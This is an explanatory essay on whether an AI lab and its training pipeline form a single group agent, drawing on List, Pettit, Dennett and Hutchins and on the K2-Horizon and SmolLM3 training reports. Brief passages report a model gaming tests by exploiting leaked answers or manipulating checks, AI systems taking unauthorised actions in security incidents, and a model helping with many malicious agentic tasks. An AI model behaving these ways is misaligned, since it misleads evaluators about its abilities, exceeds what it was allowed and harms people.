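# Whether an AI lab and its training pipeline form a single agent

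## The question and how a training pipeline works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Researchers at a company or institute (a "lab") collect a very large body of text and run an algorithm that uses it to adjust billions of numbers inside the program until the predictions improve. The researchers then test the result, change something and run the algorithm again. They need the algorithm because they could not set the numbers themselves, but it cannot choose the text or decide when the model is good enough to release.

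A lab-pipeline system is a research team together with its training algorithm, tests, records and decision procedures. Philosophers have argued that some firms, courts and states are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that belong to the organisation. The question is whether a lab-pipeline system is an agent in that sense. This is separate from the more familiar question of whether the finished model is an agent, and from whether the company that owns the system is a legal person.

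There are three possible answers. The lab and its pipeline may form a single group agent, meaning an organised collective that has its own beliefs and goals, or states that function like them, and acts on them. The system may instead contain several agents, the researchers, who act jointly and use the training software as a tool, however elaborate. Or it may be a case of distributed cognition, an idea Edwin Hutchins developed from watching crews at work. A ship's crew finds the vessel's position by passing bearings between people, instruments and a chart, and one can describe the whole calculation without assuming that the crew and its equipment together have goals.

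Close cooperation is not enough to make a group a single agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives the example of workers on strike. They coordinate, may share an intention and bring about a common effect, but only the individual workers are agents. List also grants that organised collectives often rely on this kind of joint action, so it can be part of what makes a group an agent. Similarly, a group agent would need plenty of information to flow within it, but that flow is not enough either.

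### Where the question comes from

List's article compares corporations and advanced AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. He expects new technology to blur the line between social and electronic hardware, and mentions "technologically augmented social systems" as one way this might happen. His main examples still keep the two separate, with firms and states as group agents and driverless cars and drones as AI systems.

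*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (*Philosophies*, 2025) argues that people and AI can together form a genuine collective agent if they meet three criteria of functional integration. The article distinguishes these hybrids from trading programs that exchange data without a common goal, and from a human body, whose cells are not agents. People in a hybrid remain agents and keep control over its goals. The article's examples are medical diagnosis and flood rescue. A 2026 online forum post uses the word "macroagent" for firms, markets and mixed teams of humans and AIs, though its author thinks most of them are not agents in the strict sense.

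Little published work asks whether an AI lab and its training process form a single agent, so anyone asking has to apply general accounts of agency to a new case. The question has practical relevance to how people attribute AI systems' actions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, observes that after recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, nobody ascribed those actions to the company collectively or to the individual developers.

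### From raw text to a released model

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data and computation into a released model. Large commercial labs disclose little about theirs. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account. It covers six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The team also released the training logs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at points during training. An open institute's pipeline may not be typical of those at closed companies, but the order of the steps is standard.

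**Data selection.** People decide what the model will learn from and in what proportions. The K2 team compared three mixtures, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in instruction-style examples. For each mixture they trained 33 small models, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to full size. In direct tests at 1.5 billion parameters, the largest scale they had run, the instruction-heavy mixture did best, with an average benchmark score of 40.5 against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. But the extrapolation to 31 billion parameters put the web-heavy mixture ahead, by 57.4 to 55.1. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team followed the extrapolation. All the production mixtures were derived from the web-heavy one, so the other two were never tested at full size.

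The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts parameters, is already involved at this stage because it trained the small models whose scores the team compared. The next step starts with a fixed recipe and a prepared collection of text. Much of that text, about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it.

**Pretraining.** Here the model learns to predict the next token. After each prediction a formula compares the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next with the ideal of certainty, and averages the shortfall over many tokens. The result is the loss, a single number that is lower when predictions are better. Most optimizers build on gradient descent, whose update is

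θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ is the list of all the parameters after t updates, and θₜ₊₁ is the list after one more. L is the loss, which depends on the parameters. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate, a small positive number. Because the gradient is subtracted, each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

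Suppose a model had a single parameter θ and its loss were (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Repeated updates bring θ close to 3. Training a language model updates billions of parameters at once in this way, and the loss depends on too many of them to plot.

The K2 team used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent gradients, uses them to scale each parameter's step, and pulls the parameters slightly towards zero. The largest model went through 450,000 updates, each on about 34 million tokens. *K2-Horizon* gives the peak step size as 0.00014. People chose this value in advance, after trials on smaller models showed that the best step size fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. They also set the amount of text per update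 and the length of the run. The run recorded a loss value for every update and saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates.

A further stage, mid-training, continues training on more carefully chosen data and lets the model handle much longer documents. The team initialized this stage by averaging the parameters of four late checkpoints instead of using only the last one.

**Training on feedback.** Labs next train the model on scores for its own attempts at tasks, because predicting text does not by itself make it good at carrying them out. The score is called the reward, and training makes behaviour that gets a higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The K2 team mostly used automated scores from test programs and other language models acting as judges.

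The method works by comparison within a group. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i receives reward rᵢ. The software then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If an attempt beats the group's average, its Aᵢ is positive and the optimizer changes the parameters to make its tokens more likely; if Aᵢ is negative, the optimizer makes them less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and the software discards it.

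People decide what earns reward. In one part of training, the K2 team gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for admitting ignorance. The size of that last reward affects how readily the model guesses. The team also trained five specialist versions of the largest model, for search, office-type work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their parameters into one model with a calculation that takes a few minutes.

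The reward curves that pass to the next step need interpretation because they can overstate how much a model has improved at its tasks. The office-work specialist's training score rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but *K2-Horizon* attributes about half of the gain to the model's learning to avoid penalties for faulty tool commands. Without the penalties, the score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%.

**Evaluation.** Researchers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, to look for weaknesses. The optimizer does not run during this stage. K2-Horizon's merged model handled some unfamiliar test software badly. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out in a computer terminal, the software rejected 3.26 of the model's responses per attempt on average because they were in the wrong format. The team then added a round of supervised fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of the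 desired behaviour) that included demonstrations recorded with that software. Rejections fell to 0.11 per attempt, and the share of tasks passed rose from 46.1% to 70.2%.

A pass is evidence, but not proof, that the model did the task. The K2 team had another company's model examine the 500 passing attempts, and it flagged 24 in which the model being tested had exploited leaked answers or manipulated the tests. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%. The people in charge decide which figure to rely on, and that choice affects what they do next.

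**Choice of checkpoint.** A long training run produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the last is not always the one to keep. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small project to build a Tamil-first language model. Its developers previewed one checkpoint publicly for four days in October 2026. They then tried a repair to it and two fresh starts from the pretrained model, and selected the checkpoint at step 700 of the second fresh start. The optimizer produced the candidates, and people chose one using the test results and their experience with the preview.

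**Release.** Once the parameters stop changing, the developers still have to decide whether to publish the model and for what uses. *K2-Horizon* ends with safety tests. In ordinary conversation, the largest model refused openly harmful requests almost every time. When it could act through software tools, it avoided giving usable help in only 58.3% of 254 malicious tasks. The team judged the larger models viable for conversational use, with further testing and external safeguards, but advised against letting any of the six models act unattended with broad authority. They released the models with that advice.

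### Two loops, one inside the other

The steps look like a line, but the work runs in circles. Inside each training run is a fast loop, in which the optimizer computes a gradient, changes the parameters and starts again. Around it is a slow loop, in which people read the results of a run and change the data, the reward or the settings for the next one. The fast loop has an exact equation. *K2-Horizon* gives none for the slow loop, but one can write it in a similar form:

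sₖ₊₁ = R(sₖ, eₖ)

Here sₖ is everything people fix before run k (data, reward, step size, length), eₖ is that run's results, and R is whatever procedure turns the old settings and new results into new settings. The fast loop changes θ while holding s fixed. The slow loop changes s, which affects θ mostly through another run. Unlike a gradient update, R includes meetings, judgment, rules of thumb and fitted curves, and nobody has written it down in full.

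*Agaram 2.5B* shows the slow loop on a small scale. Its developers planned each run in response to something they had seen in the previous model or in the public preview. A run of K2-Horizon's largest model shows how the two loops connect. The loss sometimes jumped sharply, a fault engineers call a spike. Every 30 minutes a monitoring program checked the recent loss values. If ten in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the program restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint with no human decision. The K2 team distinguished these restarts from "interventions", meaning deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code.

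Near update 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at 199,500 and spiked again in almost the same place, several times. Going back further, to 196,000, got it past that point. The spikes then recurred later in the run, which resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at 200,500 before going back to 200,000 solved the problem. The team had deliberately given the monitor no guard against such repetition, because they used repeated failure at one step as a signal that an engineer should look at the checkpoint and decide how far to go back. The run went back beyond its most recent checkpoint 40 times in total. In the first phase of pretraining, 69% of the spikes occurred on stretches of training that the team later discarded, so those spikes left no trace in the released model.

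The monitor doesn't belong wholly to either loop. It works far more slowly than the optimizer but far faster than a research meeting, and it applies a rule that people wrote. The slow loop is the one that changes the conditions under which the optimizer works, and people don't have to run it. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents can improve language models, an AI agent searches a public repository for training data, fine-tunes a model on what it selects, looks at the test scores, revises its own principles for choosing data and repeats the process. It also picks which of the earlier models to train next.

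The question about agency concerns both loops together. The fast loop by itself is an algorithm that lowers whatever loss it is given, even a badly chosen one. Without it, the slow loop is a group of people with charts but no model, and the idea of joint action describes such a group well enough. The question is harder when the optimizer's results change what the people do and their changes redirect the optimizer, as when the K2 team reversed its choice of data for large models because of curves fitted to small ones.

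## What a group must have to count as an agent

To judge whether both loops of a training pipeline belong to one agent, one needs a standard of agency that does not assume a brain. Christian List and Philip Pettit propose one in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They first say what any agent must have, and then argue that companies, trade unions, churches and governments can have it. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, their view of agency is functional, which means that it depends on what a system's states do and not on its material. Three conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent has:

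- representational states, which encode how things are and do the work of beliefs;
- motivational states, which encode how things are to be and do the work of desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

List gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it. The belief and the desire together explain the action. Moral agency requires more, so an agent in this basic sense may lack it.

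Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with a simple robot whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a surface such as a table. Its sensors register whether each glass, cup or bottle on the table is upright or on its side. When a bottle falls over, the robot's internal state changes, and the new state steers its wheels, grasping mechanism and levers until the bottle stands again. The state that registers the fallen bottle is representational, because it varies with the bottle's position and guides the robot's movements. The motivational state is the robot's lasting disposition to set fallen objects upright.

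List and Pettit add three standards of rationality. An agent's attitudes, meaning its beliefs and goals or their counterparts, must fit the facts, so the robot should register a bottle as fallen only if it has fallen. The attitudes must fit one another, so the robot should not register the same bottle as both fallen and upright. They must also fit the agent's actions, so a robot that registers a fallen bottle should go and lift it. The robot can still be an agent if it sometimes misjudges a bottle's position in bad lighting or knocks a cup off the table. Pettit asks only for reliability in normal circumstances, but he wants independent criteria for what is normal, because otherwise an observer could excuse any failure by calling the circumstances unusual.

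Groups have particular trouble being consistent, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma.

### Robustness and outside control

Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, even though it reliably turns to face the sun, because it copes with very little variation beyond the sun's angle. The robot adjusts to objects of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions, so it keeps pursuing its goal when the situation changes. For an organisation to satisfy this requirement, there must be some fact about what it would do in situations it has not yet faced, at least within the range it is set up to handle. Pettit accepts that this fact may be indeterminate in some respects.

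The pattern must also survive changes in how the states are physically realised. An engineer could replace the robot's camera with a laser scanner, and the robot would still register fallen bottles and lift them. In a group, the states depend largely on people. A company's testing policy might rest on one manager's memory this year and on a written procedure next year, and still be the same policy. Pettit therefore expects a group agent to be able to keep updating its attitudes as its personnel change. If the pattern broke down when one employee left, it would be more natural to credit the beliefs and goals to that employee.

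He also excludes systems that someone controls or has scripted from outside, such as a marionette or a look-up table. A skilled puppeteer can make a marionette reach for a cup wherever the cup is, whether the marionette is made of wood or plastic. Its behaviour is therefore robust in both ways, but the puppeteer is the one who sees the cup and wants the marionette to reach it. A look-up table pairs every possible input with a ready-made response. If its author had thought of everything, the responses would always be suitable, but they would reflect the author's beliefs and goals. No state inside the table would keep track of the surroundings or combine with other states to produce an action.

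Pettit allows that agents often have their goals because someone designed them that way. The bottle robot's designer, for example, gave it a goal but doesn't steer its arm.

None of these philosophers had AI labs in mind, so applying their standards to one extends their work. One standard excludes systems controlled from outside. Considered alone, training software looks rather like a marionette, since people choose the loss it lowers, the data it uses and how long it runs. If the researchers are parts of the system, however, this control comes from inside it. The system could then fail the standard only if the real decisions came from somewhere else, for example from executives who dictate every goal to a research team that carries out their instructions.

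### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

Nobody can see a company's beliefs, so an observer has to infer them from its behaviour. The best-known account of how this works comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance ignores the material and assumes the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

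An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires given those beliefs. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less when the system's behaviour requires it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

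Suppose a lab's new model does badly on programming tests. Because the lab has received the results, an outsider could attribute to it the belief that the model is weak at programming, along with a desire to release a model that programmers will use. The outsider could then predict that the next training run will include more programming data, without knowing who works at the lab or who attended which meeting.

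For Dennett, anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He finds the strategy useful for mammals, clams and chess computers, and even for thermostats and lightning. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The standard is harder to meet than these examples suggest. An observer gains little from crediting a thermostat with a belief about the temperature, because its design already predicts when it will switch off the boiler. Similarly, one could say that the monitoring program that restarted K2-Horizon's training runs wanted to avoid spikes in the loss, but its written rule about recent loss values gives the same predictions more precisely. The update equation does the same for the optimizer.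 If the intentional stance is worth taking towards a lab-pipeline system, it must be for the slow loop or for the two loops together.

For Dennett, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be successfully predicted by attributing beliefs to it. List treats such success as evidence of agency, because on his realist view a system must actually have representational and motivational states and the capacity to act on them. Dennett and List could disagree about a perfect look-up table. Its behaviour would be easy to predict by attributing beliefs to it, which seems to be enough for Dennett's definition, but List could say that the evidence was misleading.

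List's own case for group agents is an indispensability argument, with two premises:

1. Ascribing intentional agency to certain organised collectives is indispensable for explaining their behaviour.
2. If ascribing a property to something is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

List argues that we have a provisional justification for assuming that collectives such as firms and states really are intentional agents. His first premise is that explaining their behaviour requires treating them as agents, and he supports it with examples from social science. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in a game. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested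 agent better than any human being does. His second premise is that we have reason to believe in the things our explanations require, just as we believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because we cannot explain certain phenomena without them. The justification is provisional because a theory may turn out to be wrong, or there may be special reasons to doubt it.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is the weaker one. It is convenient to say that a firm wants profit, but that does not show the description is indispensable. Moen (2023), for example, doubts in *Groups as fictional agents* that group agency is more than a fiction. Economists can model an AI company like any other firm, but this supports the agency of the company and does not show that its optimizer is part of the agent. No established theory treats researchers and a training algorithm together as one rational actor.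 Anyone who claims that they are one has to identify particular facts about the lab that are hard to explain otherwise.

Internal disagreement would not rule out a lab and its training pipeline being a single agent. List accepts that members of a group agent may have lasting conflicts about its direction, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall.

### Acting together without forming an agent

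List's argument covers only collectives whose behaviour we cannot explain without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. As with his strikers, he holds that when villagers cooperate to provide something for the whole village, the agents are still the individual people, however much they gain from cooperating.

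Pettit offers a more detailed case, in which some people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to do it alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain, and each can see that enough others will join in, so they rescue the child together. Pettit then supposes that a life raft had been lying nearby, or that the same people had been hiking and had come across the child on a crumbling cliff edge. The group's organisation doesn't determine what it would have done, so one could only guess what plan such helpful people would have come up with. They had a plan for the rescue but, unlike a corporation or a club, no procedure for making plans in other situations.

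Pettit describes the rescue as shared agency in the sense of Michael Bratman, whose theory of acting together, along with Margaret Gilbert's, has been especially influential. Both philosophers ask what must be true of the participants, which is a different question from whether the group is an agent. For Bratman, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, their more detailed plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. If one is set on painting it red and the other blue, their plans do not yet fit. Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which the participants make together and none can cancel alone. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to object. Bratman does not think that acting together always involves such obligations.

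Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory, which relies on conceptual and logical argument, with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experiments on how people align their intentions. The empirical literature on acting together thus has no close counterpart for group agents.

A research team would easily meet Bratman's conditions. Its members intend to train a model together, and their plans for the data, the code and the tests have to fit together or the run will fail. Gilbert's account might also apply, since a researcher who abandoned the project halfway through would owe the others an explanation. The optimizer meets neither set of conditions, because it has no intention to act together with the researchers and cannot commit itself to anything. If these theories are complete, the researchers act jointly and the optimizer is their tool.

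List and Pettit's account more easily allows a lab and its pipeline to form a single agent, because the parts of an agent need not be agents. An animal's cells are not agents, and ants in a colony act together for common goals through more or less mechanical behaviour. In Pettit's view, human groups differ because they depend on their members' acquiescence. Each member must knowingly, though not necessarily willingly, go along with the role the organisation assigns and accept that others play theirs. Someone who takes a job to avoid starvation still acquiesces. An optimizer cannot acquiesce, so it cannot be a member in this sense, but it could still be a part of the agent, as a company's accounting system might be. The lab and its pipeline would then combine people who go along with procedures and software that runs as mechanically as a cell, a mixture that Pettit does not discuss.

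### Giving one's word and having one point of view

Some standards require more than beliefs, goals and action. In an earlier chapter, *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), Pettit argued that we recognise groups as agents only by engaging with them as we engage with people. They give us their word, and we hold them to it. He concluded that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments with others.

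In his later article, Pettit explains that a group gains this ability when its members accept a voice that speaks for all of them. The voice may be a single spokesperson (an idea he takes from Thomas Hobbes) or a procedure for reaching decisions. When the voice states the group's beliefs and goals, it establishes them rather than reporting what the group already thinks, because the members then act accordingly.

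A person who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say "I was wrong about my own mind" or "I changed my mind". A group cannot use the first excuse, because its statement was not based on evidence about what the group thought. It can also give up the second excuse by pledging to act, if the benefits of being trusted are large enough to keep it from changing its intention. Pettit limits such pledges to intentions, because a group's beliefs have to change with the evidence.

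The 2014 claim is about how we recognise group agents, and a group might be an agent without anyone noticing. In the later article, Pettit says that strictly speaking a group could be an agent with the other elements alone, but that the ability to commit itself inevitably comes with them. If a lab could not speak for itself, that would therefore be some reason to doubt that it is an agent, but not proof that it isn't.

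A company can promise not to release a model before certain tests, and outsiders can hold it to that. It is less clear that a lab and its pipeline together have a voice separate from the company's. A small lab with a dominant director may also not be a group agent. Pettit notes that if one person settles all of a group's goals and beliefs and everyone else acts on them, we may see one powerful individual rather than a group agent.

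In *The Bounds of Agency*, Carol Rovane requires a commitment to overall rational unity within a single point of view. Having such a point of view involves bringing relevant considerations together, resolving conflicts among them and working out what is best to do in light of them all. Her concern is with persons, meaning agents that can engage one another in argument and criticism. She holds that many human beings could together form one person, and that one human being could contain several persons.

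Voting may not give a group reasons of its own, even when the results are consistent. Suppose a university philosophy department votes for a foreign-language requirement. Some members want students to read philosophy in other languages, while others think the requirement will improve the department's reputation. The department now has a policy but no reason of its own for it. To have one, its members would need to share all their considerations, weigh them together, and use the reasons they agreed on to guide later decisions too.

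K2-Horizon's choice of training data is a promising case by this standard. The team had direct results favouring one mixture and an extrapolation favouring another, compared them and chose. If the team then applied the same reasoning about extrapolation to later choices, it would be starting to act from one point of view. The optimizer produced much of the evidence but did not weigh it. A lab might therefore come close to Rovane's standard as a group of people while the full lab-pipeline system did not. That would count against calling the system a person, but it might still be an agent in List and Pettit's more modest sense.

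### A checklist for a lab-pipeline system

These standards lead to seven questions about a lab and its pipeline. The assessments are provisional and would vary between labs.

1. Does the system have states that track how things are and guide what it does next? This should be easy to show. Loss records and test results vary with the state of the model, and both people and software act on them.
2. Which people, machines and records belong to the system, and does control come from inside it? This is harder, because labs depend on outside suppliers, on models made by other companies and on executives with other concerns.
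3. Does the system have goals of its own that lead it to correct its course? The optimizer corrects errors constantly, but only relative to a loss that people gave it. The goals that guide the slow loop may belong to individual researchers.
4. Do its beliefs, goals and actions fit the evidence and one another? A lab will often struggle here. If its engineers plan around a test score that excludes cheating while its managers approve a release on the higher, uncorrected score, the lab has no consistent view of how good the model is.
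5. Does the pattern survive changes in the situation and in the people and machines that carry it out? Replacing computer chips should make little difference. Replacing the head of research might make a great deal, and unfamiliar situations are a harder test than routine faults.
6. Does treating the system as one agent explain anything that the members' actions, together with their tools, do not? This is probably the hardest question, since joint action already accounts for so much of what a research team does.
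7. Can the system give its word and answer for it, and does it reason from a single point of view? Only the stricter standards require this. A company can make commitments, but a training algorithm contributes nothing to them except evidence.

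## Tracing what the system represents during a training run

A record from a training run is a representational state of the lab-pipeline system only if it tracks how things are, changes when they change, and guides what happens next. Some of the many records a run produces are never read, so a folder of loss values doesn't prove that the system has anything like beliefs. Checking whether a record qualifies means tracing where it came from, who or what received it, and what they did differently because of it.

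The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed a method for tracing what a system represents while working as a civilian researcher for the US Navy in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a ship's whole navigation team as one computing system. He describes computation as the movement of a representation through a series of media, such as speech, a written log and a chart. An observer can watch the representation pass from one medium to the next, which is much harder to do with one person's thoughts.

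*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) gives two principles behind the method. The first is that the unit of study is whatever set of elements works together on a task, which may be larger or smaller than a person. The second is that the observer should look beyond the symbols inside people's heads, because people do part of their thinking by arranging and reading things around them. The work can also be spread over time, when the product of an earlier event changes a later one. Investigators study events more than opinions, using recordings where possible, and they need expertise in the field. To trace a training run, for example, they would need to know what a learning rate is.

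### From a landmark to a line on the chart

Hutchins's main case is a naval helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, passing through San Diego harbour. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten people finds the ship's position, usually every three minutes.

Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through instruments that show each landmark's bearing, or direction from the ship. The bearings are measured from true north, which a gyrocompass finds with a spinning rotor. The operators report the bearings over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes them in a log and repeats them aloud, and a plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each one on the chart as a line through the landmark.

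One bearing is not enough to fix a ship's position. If a lighthouse lies due east, the ship could be anywhere on a line running west from it. A second bearing gives a second line, and the ship should be where the two cross. A third line checks the other two. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and the crew assumes the ship is inside it. If the triangle is large, someone has probably misread a scale, misheard a number or sighted the wrong landmark.

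The plotted position meets all three conditions for a representational state. It depends on where the ship is, the crew redraws it every few minutes, and the navigator uses it when giving orders to the person steering. But nobody on the team is aware of the whole process at any moment. An operator at the side of the ship has to find a landmark and read out a number on time, and can do that well without knowing the ship's position.

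Hutchins argues that the instruments give the crew a different problem to solve, rather than strengthening their mental abilities. Calculating a position from three angles would take trigonometry, but the plotter only has to line up a tool and draw. A loss curve helps researchers in a similar way, because they can easily see whether a line is going down, while nobody could inspect billions of parameters.

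### How the crew managed without its gyrocompass

On one approach to harbour the ship's machinery failed and the crew lost the gyrocompass. The operators could still measure each landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow, but the chart needs directions relative to true north. The crew now had to do a conversion that the gyrocompass had made unnecessary:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

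The heading comes from a magnetic compass, so it has to be corrected for the ship's own magnetism (deviation) and for the difference between magnetic and true north (variation). If the compass heading is 20 degrees, the deviation 2 and the variation 14, a landmark 60 degrees to the right of the bow has a true bearing of 96 degrees. The sum is easy to do once, but the crew had to repeat it for one landmark after another while the ship moved.

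In Hutchins's account, the team tried various arrangements in some confusion before settling into a stable way of sharing the work. They may have thought out parts of the solution, but the division of mental labour came about as each person adjusted to the demands of their own job, without anyone planning it as a whole. The result was about as good as a designer could have hoped to produce.

The crew had changed how it worked out the ship's position, although nobody had designed the new division of labour. This supports Hutchins's claim that a group can have cognitive properties that one could not predict from knowing its members. It is weaker evidence that the group is an agent, because each person's response to their immediate task explains the new arrangement, and the only goal in that explanation, getting the ship in safely, is one every member already had.

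The crew could adapt partly because its members knew something about one another's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier work by Hutchins, reports that this overlap lets the team keep going when one component fails. Pettit similarly requires a group agent's attitudes to survive changes of personnel. But when Hutchins simulated communities of small neural networks that exchanged information, he was surprised to find that more communication sometimes made a group do worse. A group that shares every early guess may settle on a wrong one before any member has had time to reach a different one.

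### How a cockpit keeps track of its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies the method to an airliner coming in to land. As the aircraft slows, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces that let the wing produce enough lift at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

Suppose the display in an MD-80 jet shows a weight of 121,600 pounds. The pilot who is not flying opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds and props it where both pilots can see it. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of the airspeed dial to match the card. One marks 227 knots, the minimum speed with the flaps and slats retracted, and another marks 128 knots, the landing speed with the flaps fully extended. Ten or fifteen minutes later, as the needle approaches a marker, the pilot who is flying calls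 for the next flap or slat setting.

Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representation, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do. He thinks it is a mistake to call the markers an aid to the pilots' own memory, because pilots who use them don't remember the speeds any better. They judge whether a needle is close to a marker, which is a different and easier task.

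Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, but he describes this account as somewhat stylised, and its procedures come from an airline's operations manual. A later article, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that the account falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system of people and machines. An AI lab's written procedures call for the same caution, because they show how information should travel and one still has to find out whether it did.

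### A fault in a real training run

Hutchins's method suits the training of language models well, though he did not study it, because much of the work takes place in files and charts that outsiders can sometimes read. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open models and the tools for building them, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It covers the failures as well as the final recipe. The full run used 11 trillion tokens, but the team had to restart it after the first trillion because of a bug.

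Like most large models, SmolLM3 was trained on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. One way to share the work is tensor parallelism, which cuts the model's tables of numbers into slices and gives each GPU a slice. Before training starts, each GPU fills its slice with random numbers. A formula generates these from a starting number called the seed, so two GPUs that use the same seed will generate the same numbers.

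According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the guide, every processor in a group used the same seed, so they all drew the same starting numbers. If a layer of four units is split between two processors, and the first draws 0.3 and −1.1 for its two units, the second draws the same values. The layer then has two pairs of identical units, and if the units in each pair go on to receive the same updates, they duplicate each other's work. The run can continue without crashing, and the model still learns, but less well than it should.

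The information about this fault travelled in four steps:

1. After about a trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than the team expected.
2. The team looked for a cause and found the shared seed.
3. They changed the code to add each processor's number within its group to the seed. With a seed of 42, for example, processors 0 and 1 would now use 42 and 43.
4. They restarted the run from the beginning, because the fault had been there since the first random numbers.

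The restart threw away a stretch of training equal to about 9% of the full run. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the guide, reports that experiments and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run. The final run must then have taken fewer than 320,000 GPU-hours, and the discarded trillion tokens, at the same rate, fewer than about 29,000. So the team was prepared to give up a lot of compute because of what it inferred from its measurements.

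The team could not have decided to restart from the measurements alone. A score is disappointing only relative to an expectation, and a team bases its expectations on earlier models and on ablations, which are small experimental runs that test one change at a time. The expected score worked rather like a speed bug on a dial, because the team could compare the actual score with it and see that something was wrong. But the expectation itself might have been wrong. Hugging Face warns that promising results from small experiments sometimes fail to carry over to larger models, so the team could settle the matter only by finding the bug in the training run.

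A record can carry information about a fault without representing it. The shared seed affected the model from its first update, and so affected every loss value that followed. But until the team diagnosed the fault, no person or program treated those values as a sign of a bad seed. The loss curve represented how well the model was predicting text. The system came to represent the fault only with the diagnosis, and it then kept the result in the corrected code. Future runs with that code will avoid the problem even if everyone who found it has left.

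SmolLM3 had another fault, which the team traced through a different record. Throughput, the rate at which the processors get through training data, kept dropping. Slow storage was one possible cause, but the drops continued when the data was on local storage. The actual cause was the program that fed data to the model, which built an index that grew with the number of training steps and caused problems with shared memory. The team replaced the program and the drops stopped. The team changed its explanation in response to the evidence, as it should if the system is to represent itself accurately.

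Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), reports that the finished model outperformed Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two models of about the same size. That fits the diagnosis but doesn't show how much the repair helped, because the team did not train the faulty version to the end for comparison.

### Which records count

The same three conditions can be applied to other records from SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon, the run whose monitoring program restarted training when the loss jumped.

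| Record | What it tracks | When it changes | What it guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss values, K2-Horizon | Errors in predicting text | At every update | Automatic restarts, and engineers' decisions to go further back |
| Test results, SmolLM3 | Performance on chosen tasks | When the team tests a new checkpoint | The search for the bug, then the restart |
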